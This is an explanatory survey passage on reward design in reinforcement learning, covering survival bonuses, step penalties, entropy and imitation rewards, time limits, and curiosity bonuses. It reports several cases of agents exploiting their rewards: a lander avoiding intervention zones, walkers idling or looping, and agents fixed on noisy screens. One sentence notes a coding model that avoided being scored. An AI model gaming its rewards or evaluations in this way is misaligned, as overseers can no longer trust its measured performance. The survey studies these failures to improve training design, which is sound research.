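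An agent can also avoid penalties by staying away from where they occur. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander with a supervisor that stops the run if the craft descends too fast near the ground. One method trained the lander only to avoid these stops, and the lander learned never to approach the ground. Landing well would also have avoided the stops, but the training signal did not favour it. One coding model similarly avoided being scored.

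### Constants hidden in the learning algorithm

Some learning algorithms add a constant to the reward, so one can remain even after a designer deletes every survival bonus and step penalty. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The agent receives this bonus on every step until the episode ends, so it works as a survival bonus.

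*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows how an entropy reward can discourage an agent from ending an episode. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of five positions, loses 0.05 on each step and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. A completely random policy has an entropy of about 0.7, so an entropy weight of 0.2 adds 0.14 per step and turns the loss of 0.05 into a net gain of 0.09. Agents trained with this fixed weight made hardly any progress towards the right end. When the algorithm could reduce the weight during training, the agents eventually succeeded every time, but they took longer than agents without the entropy reward.

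The same thing happened to a simulated two-legged walker that could earn 300 for covering the full course and lost 100 for falling. Soon after a million training steps, most of its episodes ran to the 1,600-step time limit. When Yu and colleagues examined one of the policies at two million steps, the walker was doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. It still behaved this way even though the entropy reward had started to decay at about 1.2 million steps and was very small by then.

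For continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, typically when the range of possible actions is narrow. The hidden constant then acts as a step penalty, which encourages the agent to end episodes early.

Yu and colleagues tried two corrections. One subtracts the running average of the entropy reward, so that entropy adds nothing per step on average. The other removes entropy from the value estimates but still uses it in policy updates to keep the policy varied. Agents solved the chain task with either correction, and the second did better on a harder version of the walking task, with obstacles and pits. But on four standard locomotion tasks, neither had a clear overall advantage over the original algorithm.

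When the chain was changed so that reaching the right end no longer ended the task, all three versions of the algorithm performed equally well, as the formula for a constant bonus predicts. However, that prediction applies only to the best policy. In a task where a robot arm pushes a box, which also has no ending, the original algorithm did much worse than the version without the entropy reward. One likely reason is that the size of the bonus keeps changing during training, so the value estimates have to keep adjusting.

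Rewards in imitation learning can also contain a hidden constant. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that the first acts as a survival bonus and the second as a step penalty, regardless of what the expert did.

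The example has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent goes back from the second position to the first once before it finishes. With the positive reward, the step from the first position to the second is worth about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.48 and the step back about zero. At γ = 0.99, copying the expert exactly gives a return of 0.77 and looping once gives 1.06, so the agent scores higher by imitating the expert less accurately.

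Kostrikov and colleagues also isolated the effect of the constant by replacing the discriminator with an untrained one that always gave D = 0.5. The agent therefore received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end if it falls, this agent reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. A good score on such a task may therefore depend heavily on the sign of the reward. In tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

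A third reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but it tends to be negative at the start of training, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent. Agents trained with it commonly learn to end episodes early.

### Time limits mistaken for endings

A robot that falls can earn no more reward, but a time limit is often just the point at which the experimenter starts a new run. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task.

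If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. For example, an agent might be able to jump once for a reward of 1 but then lose 1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know the remaining time cannot learn this when episodes last more than one step, so its best policy is never to jump.

A similar difference appeared on Hopper with a limit of 300 steps. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to dive forward just before the end to gain extra distance. Agents that could not see the time and were trained without discounting stayed in place and collected the survival bonus. Diving is the right behaviour if the task ends after 300 steps, but a robot that had to keep going would fall over.

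If the time limit exists only to make training more varied, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when time runs out. Its target should be r + γV(s′), as on any other step, with the next state's value set to zero only at real terminations. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper agents in 200-step episodes and then let them run for up to a million steps. With this target, 7 of 40 agents lasted the full million, while the best of the 40 trained with the usual zero at the time limit lasted 7,238 steps.

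Other researchers found smaller but useful gains. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the correction raised the total reward of walking robots by about 10 to 20 per cent. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements, especially for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

The correction requires software that records why each episode stopped, and reasonably accurate value estimates. It also doesn't discourage crashing. In the pit example with γ = 0.99, idling has a discounted return of about −63 if the step penalties stop after 100 steps, but −100 if they continue indefinitely. The correction therefore lowers the estimated value of idling, which makes the pit look better by comparison.

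### Remedies for early ending

Several changes to the pit example make even a failed attempt at the goal no worse than jumping into the pit, as long as the failure consists of wandering until the time limit:

| Change | Pit | Goal | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 | −5 | −100 |
| Crash penalty of 100 instead of 10 | −102 | −5 | −100 |
| Crash also costs 1 for each unused step | −110 | −5 | −100 |
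| Negative totals clipped to zero at each step | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Every episode lasts 100 steps | −110 | −90 | −100 |

**A larger crash penalty** is the simplest change, but its size is hard to choose. Zhao and colleagues explain that the penalty must be worse than the value of continuing from every state in which the episode might end. In the pit example, idling for the remaining 98 steps gives a total reward of −98, so the crash penalty must be larger than 98. The value of continuing also changes as the agent learns, so a penalty that works at one stage of training may fail at another.

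Too large a penalty can make the agent stay in place, like the self-driving car that Knox and colleagues discuss. Suppose the crash penalty is 1,000 and every failed attempt at the goal ends in the pit after 2 steps. The agent then does better by idling than by trying for the goal, unless its attempts succeed more than about 90 per cent of the time.

**An explicit reward after termination** replaces the zero that the agent would otherwise receive once the episode ends. For a constant reward c, adding γc/(1 − γ) to the last step's reward gives the agent everything it would have collected had the episode gone on forever. Grześ's correction to shaping, which sets the final potential to zero, produces the same extra reward. If the designer adds it to every ending, the constant no longer affects how policies rank, so a step penalty no longer encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly. Adding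 it only to crashes keeps that encouragement.

Most rewards are not constant, so the algorithm has to estimate what the agent would have received if the episode had continued. Zhao and colleagues add this estimate, γV(s′), to the last reward, then subtract 5 for a bad ending such as a fall or add 5 for a good one. They first rescale all rewards to a standard size so they can use the same 5 for every task. They compared this method with a hand-tuned crash penalty on a task in which a humanoid robot stands up, with five random seeds each. Their method led to fewer bad endings and much less variation between seeds.

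The weakness of this method is that it relies on value estimates for states where the episode has just ended, and errors in those estimates feed back into training. Zhao and colleagues advise reducing the 5 if the value estimates get worse. Kobayashi's results show a similar risk. Ignoring terminations and bootstrapping through them gave one algorithm an average return of 6,442.9 on the double pendulum with negative rewards, but gave the other only 61.2. His own method, which deliberately underestimates the value after an ending, raised those figures to 8,132.1 and 6,019.9. However, it did worse on one of the reaching tasks than the usual value of zero.

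For imitation learning, Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, by comparing how the expert's and the agent's episodes finish. This removed the need to choose between a positive and a negative reward for each task. They also tried adding the sum of later rewards to the last step, as in the formula above, but found that much less stable in practice.

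Some training code for legged robots has an option to **clip negative totals to zero**, so the agent receives zero for any step whose reward terms add up to less than that. The agent can then never gain by ending an episode to escape penalties. But the penalties stop working whenever they outweigh the positive terms, which is most of the time for an untrained robot. In the pit example, the agent is not penalized for falling or idling, and it gets the same total reward whether it reaches the goal early or late. Adding the crash penalty after the clipping discourages falling again, but brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's size.

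Fixed-length episodes remove the incentive because every policy collects the constant the same number of times. But the agent in the pit example would waste computing time by spending 98 of its 100 steps in the pit. To avoid this waste, Zhao and colleagues recommend ending an episode once a robot has fallen and cannot recover.

A robot that is allowed to carry on after a fall may also learn to make use of the ground.

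*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment with an algorithm that searches for varied gaits, including ones in which the feet rarely touch the ground. When researchers removed the rule that ended an episode if the simulated walker's body dropped too low, the walker fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* ends the episode with a probability of only 1 per cent on each step that the robot is tilted more than 63 degrees from upright. This gives the robot about 100 steps on average to recover its balance, without letting it lie on the ground until the time limit.

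Designers can also keep the reward unchanged and make early attempts more likely to succeed. Zhao and colleagues use simulated forces to hold a humanoid robot upright, like a harness, and gradually remove them over the first 2,000 training iterations. Across five seeds, robots trained with the harness got through the initial period of negative rewards faster and ended with higher rewards than robots trained without it.

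## How do survival bonuses, step costs and progress rewards steer exploration?

Survival bonuses, step penalties and progress rewards all affect what an agent tries next, and it has a limited number of tries. Removing a reward term can therefore stop an agent from finding the best policy even when that policy hasn't changed, as happened when the walking robot lost its progress reward.

### Rewards for a limited learner

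Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this as the reward design problem. They separate the designer's objective, which scores behaviour, from the reward that the agent learns from. The designer's task is to choose the reward r that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of J(behaviour of the agent when it learns from r)

Here J is the designer's objective. An agent that could find the best policy for any reward would do best if the reward r equalled J. An agent with little training time, or one that plans only a few steps ahead, may score higher on J by learning from a different reward. The right reward therefore depends on the agent, and a term that helps one learning algorithm may hinder another.

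*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* shows how much the choice of reward can affect learning, using a small grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava, and one move in five slips sideways. The researchers generated about 10 million random reward functions, kept the roughly 5,000 that made the intended policy the best one, and trained agents on each with Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every state. Although these rewards all had the same best policy, the agents differed greatly in how often they preferred the right action during the first 10,000 steps.

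Agents tended to learn faster from rewards that would still favour the right actions if the agent gave less weight to future rewards. The researchers also looked for a large action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Errors in an agent's value estimates can easily hide a small gap.

The usual reward for this grid is 1 for the goal, −1 for the lava and −0.04 per step. An optimiser searching for a reward that is easier to learn from set these values to about 0.61, −1 and −0.022, which makes the lava count 1.6 times as much as the goal. Over 100,000 steps, agents preferred the correct action 88 per cent of the time with the new values and 84 per cent with the old ones.

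### Two experiments with the survival bonus

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained robots to walk in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their method makes a random change to the policy's parameters, runs one episode with the change and one with its opposite, and moves the parameters towards whichever scored higher. The reward for the Humanoid robot includes a survival bonus of 5 per step, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects 5,000, less a small effort penalty. The search kept finding policies that stood still.

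Mania and colleagues argue that the survival bonus discourages policies that fall early, which must be explored to find policies that walk. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. Their best Humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500, the highest reported score at the time, and the bonus can account for at most 5,000 of that. They also criticise an earlier paper for using a score of 2,500 as its threshold on this task, since a robot can pass it without taking a step.

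However, they give no scores for the same search with the bonus left in, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, had the same problem with a related search method and a neural-network policy. Their Humanoid also stood still, and they also subtracted the 5 points without reporting a comparison.

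*Learning to Locomote* does make the comparison, but with a different result. It trained Walker2D, a two-legged robot, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, running each version ten times and leaving the bonus out of the test score. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced and never stepped forward, much like the Humanoid. With no bonus, it learned to fall forward. Only the default bonus of 1 produced good walking.

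Deleting the bonus was part of a successful method in one case but prevented walking in the other. The experiments used different robots and simulators (*Learning to Locomote* used PyBullet), and their learning algorithms also explore differently. *Learning to Locomote* used TD3, which estimates the return from each action, uses those estimates to improve the policy, and explores by adding a little random noise to every action. Mania and colleagues' search keeps the policy fixed for a whole episode and compares undiscounted total scores, without estimating the return from each action.

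Discounting alone could produce this disagreement. Suppose an untrained robot can do three things. It can lunge, which earns 4 per step for moving forward but ends in a fall after 30 steps. It can stagger, earning 1.5 per step for 90 steps before it falls. Or it can stand still for 1,000 steps and earn nothing but the bonus. These numbers are invented, but the discount factor of 0.99 is the one used with TD3:

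| Attempt | Discounted, bonus 0 | Discounted, bonus 1 | Discounted, bonus 5 | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 1 | Total, bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 104 | 130 | 234 | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| Stagger | 89 | 149 | 387 | 135 | 225 | 585 |
| Stand still | 0 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Staggering is the most promising start for a robot that has to learn to walk. With discounting, it has the highest return only when the survival bonus is 1. Lunging has the highest return with no bonus, and standing still does with a bonus of 5. Without discounting, staggering has the highest return only when there is no bonus. The results differ because discounting makes 1,000 steps of standing worth only about as much as 100.

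In *Learning to Locomote*, robots were more likely to get stuck standing when the policy chose target joint angles instead of torques. With target angles, the policy can hold a pose and collect the survival bonus by repeating the same output. Starting early episodes from a wider range of poses got Walker2D past this stage.

Together, the experiments show that neither zero nor a large bonus is a safe default. Because they differ in many ways, it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results. Finding out would require training both algorithms on the same robot in the same simulator, with the same set of bonuses.

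### Why a step penalty can speed up the search for a goal

A step penalty can help an agent find a goal it has never seen. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent starting with no knowledge may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the environment, even if every action has a predictable result. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that the problem becomes tractable if the designer penalises every action or changes the agent's initial estimates. For Q-learning with a step penalty, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* gives a bound on the number of steps that is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

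Suppose, for example, that an agent starts at position A in a short corridor, next to a wall, and has to pass B and C to reach the goal. It can move left or right, but moving left at A leaves it where it is. Its value estimates all start at zero, and it always takes the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random.

If the agent's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, all its value estimates stay at zero until it gets there. Until then its actions are tied, so it moves at random and takes 12 moves on average to reach the goal.

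Now suppose each move has a reward of −1 instead. After every move, the agent replaces its estimate for that move with −1 plus the best estimate at the position it has reached. The table follows an agent that is unlucky enough to break every tie by going left:

| Move | Position | Direction | New estimate for that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Left | −1 |
| 2 | A | Right | −1 |
| 3 | B | Left | −2 |
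| 4 | A | Left | −2 |
| 5 | A | Right | −1 |
| 6 | B | Right | −1 |
| 7 | C | Left | −2 |
| 8 | B | Right | −1 |
| 9 | C | Right | −1 (goal) |

Each move the agent tries looks worse afterwards, so it soon prefers one it has tried less. Even with the worst luck, it reaches the goal in nine moves, whereas with only the goal reward, the same luck would leave it walking into the wall forever.

The advantage is much larger when a mistake erases the agent's progress. Suppose the corridor has 20 positions and any move to the left sends the agent back to the start. An agent choosing at random needs about 2.1 million moves on average, because it must move right 20 times in a row. With the step penalty, the agent needs fewer than 1,000, because each move lowers the sum of its 40 estimates by about 1 on average and no estimate can fall below −21.

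The difference does not come from which policy is best, because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order when γ is below 1 and only the goal ends the episode. Reaching the goal on step n gives a return of γⁿ⁻¹ with the goal reward and −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) with the step penalty. The second return is the first multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), minus the constant 1/(1 − γ), so the order is unchanged.

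The step penalty also gives a larger action gap than the goal reward. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* tested both on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. At the far end of the chain, one wasted move lowers the return by 0.0485 with the step penalty but by only 0.0024 with the goal reward. When the two terms were combined, removing the goal reward made little difference to learning, but removing the step penalty made it much slower.

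These results assume that a wrong move only wastes time. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) considers robots that might fall into a trap, such as a staircase, and for which reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. Suppose a safe route takes 30 steps, and a shortcut takes 10 but has a 10 per cent chance of trapping the robot permanently. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward and a step penalty each favour the shortcut. Without discounting, the goal reward favours the safe route, because only the probability of arriving matters. Adding a step penalty to speed up exploration may therefore also lead to a riskier policy.

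### Constants as optimistic or pessimistic starting values

The corridor agent explored because its initial estimates were too high. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to agents that estimate values with a neural network. In a task that never ends, adding −0.5 to the reward at every step lowers the true value of every action by 50 at γ = 0.99. The network's initial outputs are still close to zero, so relative to the true values they are 50 points higher than they would be without the added constant.

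As the agent tries actions, its estimates of their values fall towards the true values, while untried actions keep their high estimates, so the agent tries those next. Adding a positive constant to the reward has the opposite effect, because the actions the agent has already tried look better than the rest and it keeps choosing them. An optimistic estimate attracts the agent to an action before it has tried it, whereas an exploration bonus can reward a new action only after the agent has taken it.

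Sun and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from every reward on five tasks, including MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. This improved exploration by DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. On simulated walking tasks, they trained three value networks, adding a different constant to the reward for each (−0.5, 0 and 0.5), and picked one network at random for each policy update. This method beat ordinary TD3 in all five environments. In most of them, it also beat three otherwise similar networks trained without constants, so the extra networks alone do not explain the gain.

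In experiments where the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, positive constants improved learning and negative ones made it worse. Such an agent cannot test an action it wrongly believes to be good, so caution helps. Sun and colleagues say there is no theory yet for choosing the size of the constant.

The claim that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged does not hold in tasks where a negative constant gives the agent a reason to end the episode by falling. In Walker2D, this effect outweighed the gain in exploration. Removing the survival bonus of 1 lowers the value of staying upright by about 100 at γ = 0.99, which should have made TD3 explore more, but the robot learned to fall forward.

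### Replacing guidance with a step penalty

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested replacing a progress reward with a step penalty. They used soft actor-critic to train a simulated two-jointed arm to touch a target under three rewards. The first subtracted the distance to the target at each step and gave 1 for each step on it. The second gave 1 for each step on the target and 0 elsewhere. The third gave −1 per step until the arm nearly stopped on the target, which ended the episode.

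The arm learned fastest with guidance and slowest with the step penalty. Vasan and colleagues then tested the final policies from 30 runs of each version in episodes of 5,000 steps. The harder task had a smaller target.

| Training reward | Steps to target, easy | Steps to target, hard | Steps on target, easy | Steps on target, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance guidance | 57 | 70 | 4,174 | 4,007 |
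| 1 on the target | 50 | 72 | 4,033 | 3,825 |
| −1 until arrival | 19 | 43 | 4,492 | 4,289 |

The arm trained with the step penalty reached the target fastest and stayed on it longest. On the harder task, it also scored higher on the guiding reward than the arm trained to maximise that reward.

The experiment does not show that guidance spoils the final policy, because the second reward also contains no guidance and its results were close to those of the first. Subtracting 1 from the second reward at every step gives −1 away from the target and 0 on it, which is almost the same as the third reward. The main difference is that in the third version the arm starts again as soon as it succeeds, so it keeps practising the approach. In the other two, episodes always last 1,000 steps, and a trained arm spends most of those steps at the target. The third version also requires the arm to slow down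 as it arrives, and the constant in its reward may have made the initial estimates more optimistic. The experiment does not separate these effects.

Learning from the step penalty failed when the untrained arm hardly ever reached the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues counted these chance successes over 20,000 steps and found that the count predicted how well training would go. The count depended heavily on the time limit, after which the robot restarts from a different position. When the task was to swing a ball into a cup, an untrained policy succeeded about 47 times with a limit of 10 steps but only twice with a limit of 1,000, because it kept getting stuck in unhelpful positions.

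They suggest aiming for at least 10 hits, and used this rule to choose time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images. All four learned their tasks with the step penalty alone, after 1 to 4.5 hours of experience. On the two robot arms where they also tried a guiding reward, the step penalty gave only slightly faster policies, so the large advantage in simulation may not be typical.

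Badly designed guidance can also slow learning. In the 60-state chain, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* added a subgoal at every third state. When every subgoal gave the same reward, −0.7 instead of the usual −1, agents learned more slowly than with just the goal reward and step penalty, so removing the subgoal rewards would have helped. When the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, agents learned much faster than with equal ones.

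### Sparse and dense rewards in cyber defence

Agents that defend computer networks usually train on rewards with many hand-set penalties. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared such rewards with much simpler ones. In their main simulator, an attacker spreads from computer to computer while the agent restores machines or places decoys. They trained 25 agents for each setting with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They measured task performance by counting the compromised computers at each step, including any the agent restored before the step ended.

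| Reward per step | Average number compromised |
|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised computer, plus action costs | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 6.29 |
| −1 if all computers are compromised | 10.29 |

These averages cover networks of 2 to 50 computers and different orders of play. Three of the comparisons amount to deleting a single term. Deleting the −1 from the reward in the top row raises the average from 2.00 to 2.69, a difference small enough to be chance. Deleting only the +1 from that reward raises the average to 10.29. Deleting the action costs from the third reward hardly changes the number of compromised computers.

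Without the action costs, which were 0.5 for restoring a computer and 0.25 for placing a decoy, agents restored computers more often and used fewer decoys. Restorations rose from 81 to 88 per 100 steps when the attacker moved first, and from 41 to 60 when the defender moved first. Counting only compromised computers would not have revealed this change in how the agents defended them.

The two rewards based on extreme events performed very differently because the events occur at different rates. Each episode starts with a clean network, so even an untrained agent soon receives the +1 for that state and can learn to keep receiving it. The −1 for losing every computer becomes rarer as the agent improves, until it gives the agent almost nothing to learn from.

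A second, more realistic simulator had 13 machines, and the worst outcome was damage to an important server. Agents whose only reward was a penalty for this damage allowed it 4.93 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times for agents given the simulator's standard reward, which contains many other terms. The penalty did little to prevent the damage when agents had no other signal to learn from.

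The +1 reward had a much smaller advantage here, averaging 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41 for the standard reward. Its agents allowed damage to the server 0.28 times per episode, about nine times as often as agents trained on the standard reward, and their worst episodes were worse. Bates and colleagues stress that these agents made fewer restorations (66 per episode against 86) even though the +1 reward did not penalise them. In the first simulator, however, agents trained on the +1 reward restored a computer on every step when the attacker moved first.

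Bates and colleagues also checked whether the sign of the reward could explain the results. All their episodes last 100 steps, so adding a constant to the reward at every step cannot change which policy is best. The +1 reward still did far better than the dense rewards after the researchers subtracted 1 from it, so that the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Some constants disrupted training at first, because large constants produced large errors in the value estimates. The software's limit on the size of each update then also held back changes to the policy. The constant mattered much less once they gave the policy and the value estimator separate networks and limits, and retuned the training settings.

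They do not claim that sparse rewards are better in general, and they note that their agents start each episode in or near the goal state. The walking robot starts ten metres from its dock, so it would probably learn nothing from its success reward alone.

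## What happens when curiosity bonuses, or the task reward itself, are taken away?

When an agent is unlikely to reach its goal by chance, designers often add an exploration bonus, also called a curiosity or intrinsic reward. Without it, the agent may never find the goal. If designers instead remove the task reward and keep only the bonus, the agent may still learn the task, as long as doing it keeps leading to something new.

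### How an exploration bonus is calculated

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β is the weight of the bonus, a common form is:

bonus = β/√N(s)

With β = 0.1, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01. According to *RLeXplore* (2024), count-based methods perform near-optimally when the number of states is finite, but scale badly to observations such as images. A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so nearly every count would stay at 1.

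*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced pseudo-counts to deal with this. A model of past observations gives the current image a probability p, which would rise to p′ after one more viewing. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the pseudo-count as p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). If one more viewing raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2. For a familiar image, another viewing hardly changes the probability, so the pseudo-count is large and the bonus small.

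Other bonuses measure surprise. One neural network summarises each state s as a list of numbers φ(s), and another predicts the next state's summary from the current state and action. The bonus grows with the squared distance between the prediction φ̂(s′) and the actual summary φ(s′):

bonus = β‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The bonus shrinks as the predictions improve. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a simpler prediction target in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the output of a fixed network with random weights applied to the agent's observations. Agents trained with both this bonus and the game's own score exceeded average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore.

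### When the bonus competes with the task

A large bonus can make exploring more rewarding than finishing the task. Suppose an agent already knows a route to a goal worth 1, but could spend the episode in a side room with 30 states it has never visited. With β = 0.1, the first trip through the room earns 3. The kth trip earns 3/√k, so by the tenth trip the goal is the better choice. If the visit counts reset every episode, the room is worth 3 each time, and the agent never has a reason to return to the goal.

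Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, found a case where removing the curiosity bonus improved learning. On the first level of Super Mario Bros., an agent trained with only the task reward learned a good policy within a million frames. Adding a prediction-error bonus to the task reward made learning slower and the final result worse.

The weight of the curiosity bonus matters in newer agents too. In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to describe its prediction of the next image in words. The model earned a bonus when the next image did not match its prediction. Performance was best with a bonus weight between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.5, the bonus distracted the agent from its task.

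### Removing the visit count from RIDE

RIDE combines two ideas. It rewards the agent for actions that change the summary of its state, and divides that reward by the square root of the number of visits to the new state in the current episode:

bonus = β‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖/√N(s′)

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested the exploration bonus RIDE in grid mazes that changed with every episode. One of the hardest, MultiRoomN12S10, has 12 connected rooms with the goal in the farthest. Without any bonus, the standard learning algorithm learned none of the main maze tasks because it almost never reached a reward.

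Without the visit count, the agent visited at most about 10 different states per episode in MultiRoomN12S10, compared with about 100 for the full method. After training, it went back and forth between two states whose summaries were far apart. This is the same kind of rewarded loop that kept the simulated bicycle riding in circles.

A made-up example shows why the count helps. Suppose each move between two particular states changes the summary by 1, while each move along a route through the maze changes it by 0.5. With a weight of 1, the totals over 100 moves are:

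| Behaviour | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|
| Back and forth between two states | 100 | 25.5 |
| 100 different states | 50 | 50 |

The count doesn't make the loop worthless, but each return to the same state earns less.

The version without the count could still solve the easier mazes, though it needed more training. The learning algorithm's entropy bonus sometimes helped the agent escape the loop and find the goal. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed that bonus as well, the agent either converged on a poor policy or failed completely.

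In the opposite ablation, which kept the count but removed the reward for changing the state, the agent solved none of the tasks. One likely reason is that a count gives the same bonus for any new state, however trivial. In a smaller maze, the full RIDE bonus averaged 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning, so it favoured the actions that led to new rooms.

The bonus weight could also explain part of this failure. The ablated versions kept the weights chosen for RIDE, 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the maze. The best weight for a separate agent that counted visits over the whole of training was 0.005. Raileanu and Rocktäschel did not retune the count-only version, so a smaller weight might have worked.

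A bonus can also fade without being removed. In MultiRoomN12S10, the bonuses based on prediction error and on visits over all of training fell very low early on. After 100 million frames, agents with prediction-error bonuses were still in the first two rooms. Li and colleagues call a similar problem "curiosity drain". They reset part of the prediction network whenever its error stops changing, which makes familiar states surprising again. Success rates rose after each reset.

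### Learning from curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the task reward instead. They trained agents in 54 environments, including the Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents played surprisingly well, and in many games the curiosity reward closely matched the designers' score. A plausible explanation is that games tend to show players something new when they make progress, so an agent looking for unfamiliar screens has to clear obstacles and reach later levels, even though it isn't rewarded for points.

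Predicting features from a network with random weights was enough for many of the games, but learned features seemed to generalise better, for example to new levels of Super Mario Bros.

Even without the score, the end of a game can give the agent information about the task. Prediction error is never negative, so using it as a reward partly rewards survival if rewards stop when the agent dies. Burda and colleagues avoided this by treating death as an ordinary transition to the start of a new game. The curiosity reward still discourages dying, but only because the agent returns to a familiar, predictable opening and misses what it would have found by playing on.

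Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without a task reward, in mazes of ten rooms. The table gives the farthest room that each agent reached after 50 million frames of training:

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Visit counts | 9th | 4th |
| Random network distillation | 9th | 3rd |
| Prediction of the next state | 6th | 2nd |

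An agent acting at random never left the first room of the fixed maze. All four bonuses therefore taught the agents to explore, but most of what they learned applied only to that maze's layout. When the maze changed every time, details such as the arrangement of the walls kept looking new without helping the agent get any farther.

Randomness causes a more persistent failure called the noisy-TV problem. If a television shows random pictures, an agent can never learn to predict the next one, so it can keep earning a prediction-error bonus by watching. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this kind of limitation for prediction-based curiosity in environments with randomness. RIDE tested the problem with a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. Agents rewarded for failing to predict the next state were drawn to the ball and did worse at the task. Agents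 with visit-count bonuses also needed longer, probably because each colour change created states they had rarely or never seen.

### Exploration rewards for agents that use screens and text

More recent experiments start with language models that already contain a lot of knowledge about computers and households. As with RIDE, each method's designers also ran its ablations, so they had an interest in showing that every part was useful.

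*ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to explore a Linux desktop in episodes of ten actions, with no reward for completing tasks. Its three exploration rewards measured how much the screen changed immediately after an action, how different the later screens were from the earlier ones, and how far the new screen was from a separate model's prediction. Other terms rewarded the agent for describing its intentions in words that matched the screen. The agent got no reward for an action in the wrong format.

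Removing the prediction-based reward did the most harm. The agent struggled even to write its actions correctly, and its exploration stalled early. Without the reward for immediate change, the agent kept repeating ineffective attempts. In one example, it learned to open the browser but made little progress after that. Removing the reward for differences between earlier and later screens did less harm. The prediction-based reward was not enough by itself, since an agent with only that reward also explored poorly.

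Removing the rewards for matching words made the agent describe its plans more vaguely. It wrote about looking for something interesting, whereas with those rewards it might name a particular product or news article to click on.

Niu and colleagues plot these comparisons without giving final figures for each version. They also measure success by how varied the screens are, which is close to what the agents were rewarded for. The full method raised the average variety score from 0.21 to 0.51, but this does not show that the agents became better at useful work. Some of their exploration was a new form of the noisy-TV problem, in which they got stuck clicking on the first news item or opening video sites.

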